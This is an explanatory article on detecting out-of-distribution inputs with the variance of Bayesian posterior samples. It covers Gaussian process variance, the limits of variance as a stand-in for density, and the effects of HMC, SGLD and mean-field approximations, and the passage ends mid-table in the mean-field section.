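# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with posterior sample variance, and scoring the detector with ROC AUC

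## The detector and the ideas it rests on

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A Bayesian detector samples several models from a probability distribution over possible models, runs the input through each, and measures how much their outputs differ.

A classifier trained to read handwritten digits outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit, that add up to 1. If it is given a picture of a shoe, no digit is correct, but one must still get the highest probability, which may well be above 0.9. A single network therefore gives its user little warning. Suppose the user instead has twenty versions of the network that all fit the training digits about equally well. When shown a clearly written 8, all twenty put nearly all their probability on 8. When shown the shoe, seven favour 8, five favour 2, four favour 3,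 and the remaining four split between 5 and 0. The detector measures this disagreement, which arises because the training data doesn't determine what the network should do with a shoe, so each version's answer is a by-product of how it happened to fit the digits.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution input is drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs, for example another digit from a similar group of writers and a similar scanner. An OOD input is improbable under that distribution or lies outside its support, the set of inputs the distribution can produce. These definitions follow *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021). D'Angelo and Henning offer them there only as working definitions, because no universal mathematical definition exists. They point out that without one, nobody can derive a guarantee that a detector will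 work.

The working definition also has two weaknesses. It needs a cut-off for "improbable", which the data do not determine. For continuous inputs, probability density also depends on the encoding, so a non-linear change to the brightness scale can change which images have low density, even though the pictures are the same.

In everyday usage, "out-of-distribution" is an even looser term. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four kinds of data that are called out-of-distribution, including data from a transformed version of the training distribution and data from its complement. They worry that researchers who make progress on one kind will believe they have made progress on all four.

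OOD inputs are harder to detect when they closely resemble the training data. These are called near-OOD, and inputs that plainly differ from the training data are called far-OOD. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs. A fox or a house is OOD for that model, and so is a dog of a breed missing from the training set. For a digit classifier, the notes list images of letters as near-OOD and images of clothing as far-OOD, so the shoe is an easy case. They also list old Japanese handwritten characters as far-OOD, which is a little surprising for a model of handwriting and suggests that the labels involve a lot of judgement.

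### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The idea of using twenty versions of the network comes from Bayesian statistics. A neural network computes a function $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the list of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training produces one setting of $w$, while a Bayesian approach assigns a probability to every possible setting.

It begins with a prior, $p(w)$, which states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. Next comes the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training set. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability distribution over weights (and so over functions) after seeing the data:

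$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} p\big(y_i \mid f(x_i; w)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the training set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $\propto$ means equal up to a constant factor, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A slightly worse fit to each label makes the product much smaller. If one setting gives each of 100 training labels a probability of 0.9, another gives each a probability of 0.8, and the prior rates the two settings equally, the posterior favours the first by a factor of about 130,000.

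The likelihood is a product over training inputs only, so two settings of the weights that give identical outputs on every training digit have identical likelihoods, even if their outputs on an image of a shoe differ. Only the prior can make one setting more probable than the other. This matters for detection because posterior samples can still disagree about the shoe after training if the prior gives enough probability to settings that differ on it.

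A posterior draw is one set of weights sampled from the posterior. Each draw gives a complete network, with one output for every input. A Bayesian prediction averages the outputs of many draws, and the detector also measures how much they vary. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for networks of useful size, because its normalizing constant is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. In practice, the draws therefore come from one of several approximations.

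The ideal posterior is the one that exact calculation would give from the prior and likelihood that really generated the data. Practitioners usually sample from a different posterior. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* and note that the two posteriors are the same only when the calculation is exact and the prior and likelihood are both correct. Otherwise, the spread of the draws may not match the spread of functions that are still plausible. For instance, draws from a network too simple for its task can agree closely on a bad answer.

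### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function is right. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome and remains even when the function is known.

Valdenegro-Toro illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a ruler. Repeated measurements of a table differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make the ruler less noisy. For epistemic uncertainty, he describes a model trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat. The model does poorly on cats, and more cat pictures would improve it.

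Both kinds of uncertainty can occur in the digit classifier, and they can produce the same average prediction. For a scrawl exactly halfway between a 4 and a 9, every draw might give each of those two digits a probability of 0.5. The average for 4 is then 0.5, and the variance across draws is zero. For a strange image, half the draws might give 4 a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01. The average is again 0.5, but the variance is about 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 for a probability. Variance across draws suits OOD detection because it is high for the strange image but not for the ambiguous one, which is still a digit.

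These definitions are common, but Wizgall and colleagues stress that none is universally accepted. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the extra error a model makes compared with the best possible prediction. By this definition, a model whose prediction happens to be right in a region without data has no epistemic uncertainty there, even though the training data could not have shown that the prediction was right. Spread across posterior draws avoids this problem but misses errors that all the draws share. Wizgall and colleagues also warn about using OOD detection to judge uncertainty estimates, because a detector can succeed with a wrong estimate of epistemic uncertainty and even a perfect estimate may not make a good detector.

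### The procedure in five steps

1. **Draw.** Sample $M$ sets of weights, $w_1, \dots, w_M$, from the posterior or an approximation to it. The same draws serve for every input.
2. **Predict.** Run the input $x$ through all $M$ networks.
3. **Take the variance.** With $\bar f(x)$ as the mean of the $M$ outputs, compute the posterior sample variance:

$$s^2(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f(x; w_m) - \bar f(x)\big)^2$$

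4. **Compare with a threshold.** Flag $x$ as OOD if $s^2(x)$ is at or above a chosen value, and accept it otherwise.
5. **Test on labelled examples.** Collect new in-distribution inputs and label them 0, collect OOD inputs and label them 1, and check how well the score separates the two groups.

The formula treats the output as a single number. A digit classifier has ten outputs, so this example uses the probability of an 8. Suppose that, for the shoe, this probability is 0.9 in seven of the twenty draws and 0.05 in the other thirteen. The sample variance is then about 0.17. For a clearly written 8, with all twenty draws between 0.97 and 0.99, it is at most about 0.0001. Any threshold between those values flags the shoe and accepts the digit. Practitioners commonly set the threshold using scores on in-distribution inputs held back from training, since they rarely know in advance what OOD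 inputs they will encounter.

The usual measure for the fifth step is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as the threshold changes. An AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks OOD inputs above in-distribution ones no more often than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every OOD input scores higher than every in-distribution input.

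Raina and Schmah (2025) ran an experiment similar to the shoe example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained a Bayesian network on 5,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, took 500 posterior draws, and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and shoes. They measured disagreement between the draws by mutual information instead of variance. Mutual information is the entropy (spread) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the draws' own predictions. The AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for an ordinary network scored by the entropy of its single prediction. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the clothing, the Bayesian detector wrongly flagged 21% of the digits and the ordinary network 71%.

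Much of this gain may come from averaging over draws rather than from disagreement between them, because the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, did as well or slightly better in the same test. The advantage also did not carry over to colour photographs, where Raina and Schmah started from a pre-trained network. Against pictures of textures, mutual information scored 0.56, while the ordinary network's entropy scored 0.96.

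Valdenegro-Toro reports an AUC of 0.97 on the same pair of datasets, digits and clothing, using a different approximation and entropy as the score. Even at that AUC, the scores for the two datasets overlapped, with some malformed digits scoring high and some clothing scoring very low.

The 2025 paper *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* raises a more basic objection, that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. A cat-dog classifier may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that has features which distinguish cats from dogs. Using posterior draws does not necessarily solve this problem. If a shoe contains the strokes that distinguish a 2 from other digits, and every draw relies on those strokes, all twenty networks can classify the shoe as a 2 and the variance will be low. The method assumes that the functions in the posterior agree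 on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones, as D'Angelo and Henning state explicitly, but Bayes' rule alone does not ensure this.

### Where the idea came from

The detector builds on attempts in the early 1990s to put error bars on neural network predictions. In 1991 Buntine and Weigend presented approximate Bayesian methods for estimating the uncertainty of a network's weights and predictions. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) set out a fuller framework with error bars on both the weights and the output. Thodberg's 1993 summary of that framework included an optional committee of networks to reflect uncertainty about which trained solution to choose. Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* developed a sampling approach from his 1992 report on hybrid Monte Carlo, which generates posterior draws by simulating motion through the space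 of weights.

In a 1994 paper on novelty detection, Christopher Bishop conjectured that the part of the error bar due to weight uncertainty would shrink where training data were dense. A year later, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues supported the conjecture in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, using mathematical analysis of a simple class of models and small experiments. In their analysis, each training point reduces the error bar nearby but leaves it large further away, where inputs are unfamiliar.

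Two later methods made the idea practical for deep networks. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time and treating the varying outputs as approximate posterior draws. In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell published deep ensembles, a method that trains several networks separately from different random starts and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They offered it as an alternative to Bayesian networks, though others now routinely use the trained networks in place of posterior draws. Newer work still cites both papers, including *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026), which is meant to reduce the computation needed to estimate uncertainty with large ensembles.

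OOD detection has since become a standard test for uncertainty methods. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) note in *probly*, a paper on a software package for such methods, that researchers use it mostly as a proxy for the quality of a method's epistemic uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning think this practice has misled people. When researchers report good OOD scores for a new approximation to the posterior, readers get the impression that the exact posterior would be a good detector, which is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

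## Why an ideal posterior should vary more on unfamiliar inputs

An exact posterior makes a good detector if functions sampled from it agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones. D'Angelo and Henning accept this, but they dispute the common belief that the condition holds for neural networks in general.

Posterior draws agree on familiar inputs partly because the likelihood makes functions that miss the training labels improbable. But the labels constrain a function only at the training inputs, and a newly written 8 never matches a training 8 pixel for pixel. The draws will agree on the new 8 only if the prior also favours functions that change little between similar images. Whether they disagree on an image of a shoe also depends on the prior.

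In *Regression*, the second chapter of their 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, Rasmussen and Williams imagine drawing functions at random from the prior and rejecting every one that disagrees with the training data. The functions that remain are draws from the posterior. This procedure would be far too slow to use in practice, but for Gaussian processes a short formula gives the same result.

### The variance of a Gaussian process

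A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. To specify one, a modeller chooses a mean, here zero everywhere, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which is the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. When the covariance is high, learning the value at one input reveals a lot about the value at the other.

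Gaussian processes suit this question because their posterior can be computed exactly when the noise is Gaussian, so a bad result can't be due to approximating the posterior. They are also closely related to neural networks. Neal showed that, with a suitable prior on the weights, a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide.

The variance formula is easiest to derive with a single training input $x_1$, whose label $y_1$ is $f(x_1)$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Split the unknown value $f(x)$ at a new input into a multiple of the label and a remainder:

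$$f(x) = c\,y_1 + r, \qquad c = \frac{k(x, x_1)}{k(x_1, x_1) + \sigma^2}$$

This choice of $c$ makes $r$ uncorrelated with $y_1$. For jointly Gaussian quantities, uncorrelated means independent, so seeing the label settles the first part and reveals nothing about the second. The variance that remains is the variance of $r$:

$$v(x) = k(x, x) - \frac{k(x, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1) + \sigma^2}$$

The first term is the prior variance at $x$. The second is the reduction due to the training point, and it is large when $x$ and $x_1$ have high covariance. With $n$ training inputs the formula keeps the same shape:

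$$v(x) = k(x, x) - \mathbf{k}_x^{\top}\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_x$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_x$ lists the covariances between $x$ and each training input, $K$ is the matrix of covariances among the training inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse avoids double-counting the information shared by nearly identical training inputs. As more functions are sampled from this posterior, the sample variance $s^2(x)$ of their outputs approaches $v(x)$.

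The formula doesn't include the labels. Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, so even a very surprising label doesn't change it. This is convenient for OOD detection, which is about inputs.

### One training point

A common choice is the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, under which covariance falls off with distance:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

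The length scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. The prior variance is 1 at every input, so before training the model treats no input as more familiar than another. Take $\ell = 1$, a noise variance of 0.01 and one training point at 0. The posterior variance is then

$$v(x) = 1 - \frac{e^{-x^2}}{1.01}$$

The posterior variance is about 0.01 at the training point, 0.64 at $x = 1$ and 1.00 at $x = 3$, where the training point has almost no influence. A threshold of 0.5 would flag any input more than about 0.83 away from the training point.

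That distance depends heavily on the length scale:

| Input | Variance, $\ell = 0.3$ | Variance, $\ell = 1$ | Variance, $\ell = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The kernel determines which inputs count as near each other, and the training data can help us choose it. An example in *Regression* uses data from a process with a length scale of 1 and compares three length scales by their marginal likelihood, the probability that each gives to all the training labels together. The true length scale has a clearly higher marginal likelihood than 0.3 or 3. This is a favourable case because there is only one input dimension and enough data to show how quickly the function varies.

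Adding a second training point at 2 lowers the variance at 1 further, from 0.64 to 0.36. Williams and colleagues proved that, in models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions, adding a data point never raises the variance due to weight uncertainty at any input. They also showed that this variance is always below the noise variance at a training input, which is why the variance at 0 is just under 0.01.

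### Variance as a stand-in for density

D'Angelo and Henning connect this behaviour to the density of the training inputs by writing the formula as a sum:

$$v(x) = k(x, x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x)\, k(x, x_i)$$

The coefficients $\beta_i(x)$ depend on the new input and on all the training inputs. The sum resembles kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps, so the estimate is high where many of them overlap. Under an RBF kernel, $k(x, x_i)$ is such a bump, centred on $x_i$. The posterior variance is therefore, loosely, a constant (the prior variance) minus the input density. If this were accurate, ranking inputs from highest to lowest variance would rank them from least to most probable under the training distribution.

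The analogy is rough even in one dimension. A density estimate gives every bump equal weight, while the $\beta_i$ differ. They can also be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning write that they cannot. With the settings above and training points at 0 and 1, the coefficient of the point at 0 is about −0.35 for an input at 2, though the sum stays positive. The variance also levels off as data accumulate, because it can't go below zero. Ten training points at 0 instead of one lower the variance there from 0.01 to 0.001, a tiny absolute change.

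In regions with a lot of data, Williams and colleagues derived a different approximation:

$$v(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N\,p(x)\,V(x)}$$

$N$ is the number of training points, $p(x)$ is their density, and $V(x)$ measures the size of the neighbourhood whose labels influence the prediction. Variance is therefore inversely proportional to density as long as $V(x)$ stays roughly constant. A test of this relationship used inputs from a density with two peaks and four models, three with 16 fixed functions each and one neural network with two hidden units. In all four, a plot of one divided by the variance closely followed the density.

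However, the approximation holds at best where data are dense, as they point out, and OOD inputs mostly lie where data are sparse. There the model draws on labels from a wide area, and $V(x)$ is no longer constant. A weaker result still holds: an input with zero covariance with every training input keeps its full prior variance. With an RBF kernel, this is nearly true of any input far from the data, so far-OOD inputs should score high even though the variance no longer tracks density in any detail.

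"Far" is much harder to define for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose brightness ranges from 0 to 1, and random noise changes each pixel of a training digit by about 0.1, making the image slightly grainy. The squared distance from the original is about $784 \times 0.1^2 = 7.84$. With a length scale of 1 and only that digit as training data, the variance at the grainy copy is 1.00, so the detector would score it as completely unfamiliar. Turning just eight pixels from black to white, which could add a short stroke and change what the picture shows, gives a squared distance of 8, so the kernel assigns both altered images nearly the same similarity to the original.

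A longer length scale brings the grainy digit back inside the familiar region, but it also brings in other inputs. D'Angelo and Henning found this problem in Gaussian processes trained on 1,000 images to distinguish two digits at a time. RBF kernels gave the best accuracy but were no better than others at OOD detection. With a short length scale, some genuine test digits fell outside the region of low variance, and with a long one, some OOD images fell inside it. No length scale in between could fix this, because some OOD images were closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were. They suggest that a kernel based on a better measure of image similarity might help. That seems right, but most of the difficulty would then be in finding such a measure.

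### A straight line through the origin

Variance can also be low away from the data, although the RBF example can give the opposite impression. A much simpler model shows how. Let $y = wx$ plus noise of variance 1, where the slope $w$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The two training points are at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$.

For a Gaussian, it is easiest to add up precisions, where precision is one divided by variance. The prior contributes 1, and each training point contributes $x_i^2/\sigma^2 = 1$. The posterior precision of $w$ is therefore 3 and its variance 1/3. Since the output is $w$ times $x$,

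$$v(x) = \frac{x^2}{3}$$

The variance is 1/3 at the two training points and 3 at $x = 3$, which is the ordering a detector needs. But the variance is zero at $x = 0$, where there are no data, so a detector that ranked inputs by variance would rate 0 as more familiar than the training inputs.

This model is also a Gaussian process, with kernel $k(x, x') = xx'$ and prior variance $x^2$. Training divides the variance by 3 at every input, whether or not any data lie nearby. The prior therefore determines where the variance is high or low, and the training inputs affect only its scale. Adding an intercept with the same prior doesn't fix this, because the variance becomes $(1 + x^2)/3$, which is still lowest at 0, in the gap between the two training points.

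The Bayesian calculation is still correct here. If the true relationship is a line through the origin, the output at 0 is certain, so the variance should be zero. The input is unfamiliar, but the model's assumptions determine the output. Some common neural networks also break the agreement assumption under exact inference, in less obvious ways.

### Weights that stay at the prior

Neural networks have at least one mechanism that makes predictions from different posterior draws vary more on unfamiliar inputs. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) described it while trying to explain why carefully sampled Bayesian networks lose so much accuracy on corrupted images.

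In MNIST, the corner pixels are black, with value 0, in every training image. In a fully connected network, each pixel has its own weight into each unit of the first hidden layer. On training images, the network multiplies a corner pixel's weights by 0, so they don't affect its predictions, and the likelihood is the same whatever their values. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior, and training on more digits with black corners would not change it.

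Now suppose a new image has 100 bright corner pixels, each with value 1. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 1/100 for each weight in their MNIST experiments. The bright corners then add a random amount, which differs from draw to draw and has variance $100 \times 1/100 = 1$, to the input of every first-layer unit. The same weights have no effect on ordinary digits. This comes very close to satisfying the agreement assumption.

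The result also applies to any weighted sum of the inputs that never varies in training. For example, two neighbouring pixels might vary but always be equally bright, so that their difference is constant. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the corresponding combination of weights keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues prove this by rotating the coordinates so that the sum becomes a single constant input. They also checked it on networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Neal called hybrid Monte Carlo. Along directions in which MNIST images hardly vary, the spread of the sampled weights almost exactly matched the prior.

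A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights all over the image, so no weight is used only in the corners. The mechanism instead depends on whether small patches of the new image vary in ways that training patches never did. Random noise creates such patches, but shifting a digit sideways does not. The mechanism should therefore raise the variance on noise but not on an unfamiliar picture made of ordinary-looking strokes.

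The evidence that this helps detection is indirect. Izmailov and colleagues mostly measured the accuracy of the averaged prediction, not the variance. On MNIST with added Gaussian noise, their fully connected Bayesian network classified 43% of digits correctly, compared with 71% for an ordinary network, although both scored above 98% on clean digits. This drop could occur because the posterior draws predict different classes or because they all make the same mistake. Their analysis gives some support to the first explanation. It shows that, if the weights are bounded, a large enough value at a pixel that was constant in training makes each draw's predicted class depend on that draw's weights and no longer on the rest of the image. It does not show that the draws will choose different classes.

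They regard the behaviour as a defect, and for prediction it is one. A noisy 8 is still recognisably an 8, and they think a good measure of uncertainty shouldn't indicate near-ignorance about it. But the same disagreement may be useful to someone who wants a warning whenever the scanner starts adding noise.

Ordinary training removes the effect because it finds only the single most probable setting of the weights. Under a prior that peaks at zero, that setting gives zero weight to any pixel that is always black in training. If every member of a deep ensemble is trained this way, the bright corners don't affect any member's output, and any disagreement about the image has another cause.

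Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the kind that more data can remove, but D'Angelo and Henning point out that the variance outside the support of the training distribution may never vanish, even with infinite training data. They doubt that "epistemic" is the right word for this variance, but keep it for lack of a better one. Variance that persists there helps detection, because training on more digits makes the posterior draws agree about digits without necessarily making them agree about images of shoes.

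### Variance as expected excess error

Posterior variance also has an exact meaning of its own, which has nothing to do with density. Let $m(x)$ be the posterior mean of $f(x)$, and let the label be $Y = f(x)$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For any prediction $a$, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - a)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + v(x) + \big(m(x) - a\big)^2$$

The cross terms vanish because the noise has mean zero and $f(x) - m(x)$ has mean zero under the posterior. Someone who knew the true function would predict $f(x)$ and still have an expected error of $\sigma^2$. Any expected error in excess of that comes from not knowing the function. If the model predicts the posterior mean, the last term is zero and the expected excess error is $v(x)$.

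In the RBF example, the mean prediction therefore has an expected excess squared error of 0.64 at $x = 1$ and only 0.01 at the training point. These values are averages over all the functions that remain plausible. For the true function, the excess error may be much larger, or zero by chance.

The identity also holds for a classifier's probability of an 8, with the label coded as 1 for an 8 and 0 for anything else. The average of $p(1 - p)$ over the draws replaces $\sigma^2$, where $p$ is one draw's probability of an 8. For a shoe, the identity holds only formally, because none of the digit classifier's labels is correct.

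Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, call the excess error regret, and they stress that a detector needs something else. If inputs come either from an in-distribution density $p_{\text{id}}$ or from an OOD density $p_{\text{ood}}$, the best possible score is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs than the density ratio at any given false-alarm rate. The ratio does not depend on labels, noise or prediction error, so it can flag different inputs from a score based on true regret. A one-dimensional problem in which every quantity is known exactly illustrates the difference. In one region the true function oscillates too fast for the predictor to follow, and in another the training density has a deep dip. The regret score rejects inputs where the predictor is wrong,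 while the density ratio flags inputs in the dip.

The two scores are most similar when OOD inputs are equally likely everywhere in some bounded region. The ratio is then proportional to $1/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, so ranking by it is the same as ranking by low training density. An RBF variance in few dimensions gives roughly that ranking. For the line through the origin, the two scores disagree strongly at $x = 0$, where the expected excess error is zero but the ratio is at its maximum. Variance can therefore be a good detector only where unfamiliar inputs also have high expected excess error.

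### What the word "ideal" requires

This applies to the ideal posterior, computed exactly from the prior and likelihood that generated the data. If we drew many functions from that prior and generated noisy labels from each, the average excess squared error at an input would match the average posterior variance there. Using a sensible prior, or one that gives accurate predictions on test data, is not enough to guarantee this match.

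A wrong prior can make a model's variance too low and also shift its prediction. Suppose the true length scale is 0.3, but the modeller assumes 1, and the single training label at 0 is 1. At $x = 1$ the model's variance is 0.64 and its prediction is about 0.60. Under the true prior, a training point at that distance gives almost no information about the function at $x = 1$, so the ideal variance is 1.00 and the ideal prediction is close to 0. The expected excess error is the ideal variance plus the squared gap between the two predictions, or $1.00 + 0.36 = 1.36$, more than twice the model's variance. Wizgall and colleagues call the second term the deployment gap, and the spread of the draws does not reveal it.

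The likelihood also affects how well variance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. If the modeller assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true value is 0.01, the posterior variance at the training point rises from 0.01 to 0.50 but stays at 1.00 far away, so the two are harder to tell apart. Williams and colleagues describe the opposite error. Many models assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere and estimate its level mostly from the region with the most data. If that level is low, a single training point in an otherwise empty region reduces the posterior variance there almost to zero, even though the noise in that point's label hasn't been measured.

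Nobody knows which prior or noise process is correct for real images, so researchers can compare a model's variance with the ideal variance only in artificial settings. For example, Wizgall and colleagues built tasks by pairing real inputs with labels generated from known priors.

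## Drawing the samples, and what each approximation does to the variance

A Gaussian process has a short formula for its exact posterior variance, but a neural network doesn't, because its outputs aren't linear in its weights and the prior times the likelihood has no standard form. Computing the normalizing constant by brute force is infeasible. Trying just ten values per weight in a network with 1,000 weights would take $10^{1000}$ evaluations, and image classifiers often have millions of weights.

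A computer can, however, evaluate the product at any single setting, along with its gradient, which points in the direction in which the product rises fastest. This is enough to draw samples, because the unknown constant cancels when we compare two settings. We can tell that one setting is twice as probable as another without knowing the probability of either.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding without friction over a landscape. The height of the landscape is $U(w) = -\log\,[\,p(w)\,p(D \mid w)\,]$, so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each draw takes three steps:

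1. Give the particle a random momentum $r$, with a standard Gaussian value in every direction.
2. Simulate its motion for a fixed time in many small steps. The slope changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the position.
3. Compare the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise record the old position again.

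An exact simulation of the motion would conserve energy, so the third step corrects only the error from the finite step size. With this correction, the distribution of the draws approaches the exact posterior as the run gets longer, so a long enough HMC run should produce the right variance at every input.

The time is the problem. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They simulated each trajectory for a time of $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the prior standard deviation. If the posterior were a Gaussian with that standard deviation in every direction, the particle's position would be

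$$w(t) = w(0)\cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, r(0)\sin(t/\alpha)$$

At $t = \pi\alpha/2$ the first term is zero, so the new draw doesn't depend on the old one. With their prior variance of 1/5, this time is about 0.70, which takes 70,248 steps of size 0.00001. Every step needs the gradient on the whole training set, which takes about as much computation as one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary training. They ran three chains of 290 draws on 512 specialised processors, using about as much computation as 61 million epochs. Larger steps would reduce the computation, but a tenfold increase cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%. They use HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and call it impractical for most real applications.

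### Burn-in, correlated draws and separate chains

Each HMC draw starts from the previous one, so the early draws depend on the chain's starting point, and users discard them as burn-in. Izmailov and colleagues discarded the first 50 draws of each chain because performance on CIFAR-10 rose slowly until about then.

Later draws can also be too similar to each other. If $v(x)$ is the true posterior variance and $\bar\rho(x)$ is the average correlation between pairs of draws' outputs at $x$, the expected sample variance is

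$$\mathbb{E}\,[s^2(x)] = v(x)\,\big(1 - \bar\rho(x)\big)$$

With an average correlation of 0.8 between samples, the detector's score is on average a fifth of what it should be. If the correlation were the same at every input, the ranking of inputs would not change, but the correlation may vary from input to input.

A chain may also stay in one region of the weights and never reach others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose three chains give the shoe average probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 of being an 8, with a variance of 0.01 within each chain. With only one chain, the posterior draws would seem to agree. The pooled variance is about 0.14, nearly all of it from differences between the chains.

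The statistic $\hat R$ compares the variance of the pooled draws with the average variance within a chain. It is close to 1 when the chains agree. In the CIFAR-10 run, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of predicted probabilities on test images, although it was very large for some individual weights. For a fixed amount of computation, using two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than using one.

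This is reassuring about familiar images, since the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. A detector also needs the chains to agree about unfamiliar images, but the evidence for that is weaker. One chain's most probable class matched that of the other two chains combined on 94% of ordinary test images, but on only 86% of images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Some of that drop could come from images whose top classes had nearly equal probabilities.

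### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is much cheaper because it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of training examples. It takes a small step uphill in log posterior probability and adds Gaussian noise:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\hat g(w_t) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\; z_t$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\hat g$ is the estimated gradient and $z_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. After burn-in, the user saves the weights at intervals. To compare SGLD with HMC, Izmailov and colleagues ran SGLD for 10,000 epochs and kept 900 samples.

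Langevin dynamics converges to exact posterior draws if it includes an accept-or-reject step like HMC's, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes. SGLD usually leaves that step out, and the random batches add noise of their own. A single weight with a Gaussian posterior of variance $v$ shows what this does. If the batches add noise of variance $s_g^2$ to the gradient, the draws settle at a variance of

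$$V = v\;\frac{1 + \epsilon s_g^2/4}{1 - \epsilon/(4v)}$$

Both errors increase the variance, and the step-size error has the largest effect where the data have made $v$ small. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and no batch noise, a variance of 0.05 doubles to 0.10, while a variance of 1 rises only to 1.03. The ratio between them falls from 20 to about 10. This hurts a detector that relies on the contrast in variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

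Small steps reduce this bias but make successive draws more alike, which lowers the sample variance. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that poor starting points and too few draws usually cause more error than the missing correction. They recommend running many chains in parallel, each from a separately trained network, and report that sampling then takes about as long as the initial training. Older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. They advocate sampling, and their comparisons mostly measure prediction quality instead of the variance on unfamiliar inputs.

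### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces the search for samples with an optimisation problem. The user chooses a simple family of distributions and looks for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, every weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

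The first term rewards distributions whose draws fit the labels, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. The method stores two numbers per weight, and training takes roughly as much computation as usual. After training, independent draws need only new random numbers. Keeping the correlations between weights would take far more memory and computation, since a layer of 50 units with 50 inputs each has 2,500 weights and over 3 million distinct pairs.

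Ignoring correlations between weights can remove the signal the detector uses. In a linear model with two pixels that are always equally bright in training, the labels tightly constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Suppose each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9.

| Input | Output | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels at 1 (familiar) | $w_1 + w_2$ | 0.20 | 0.38 |
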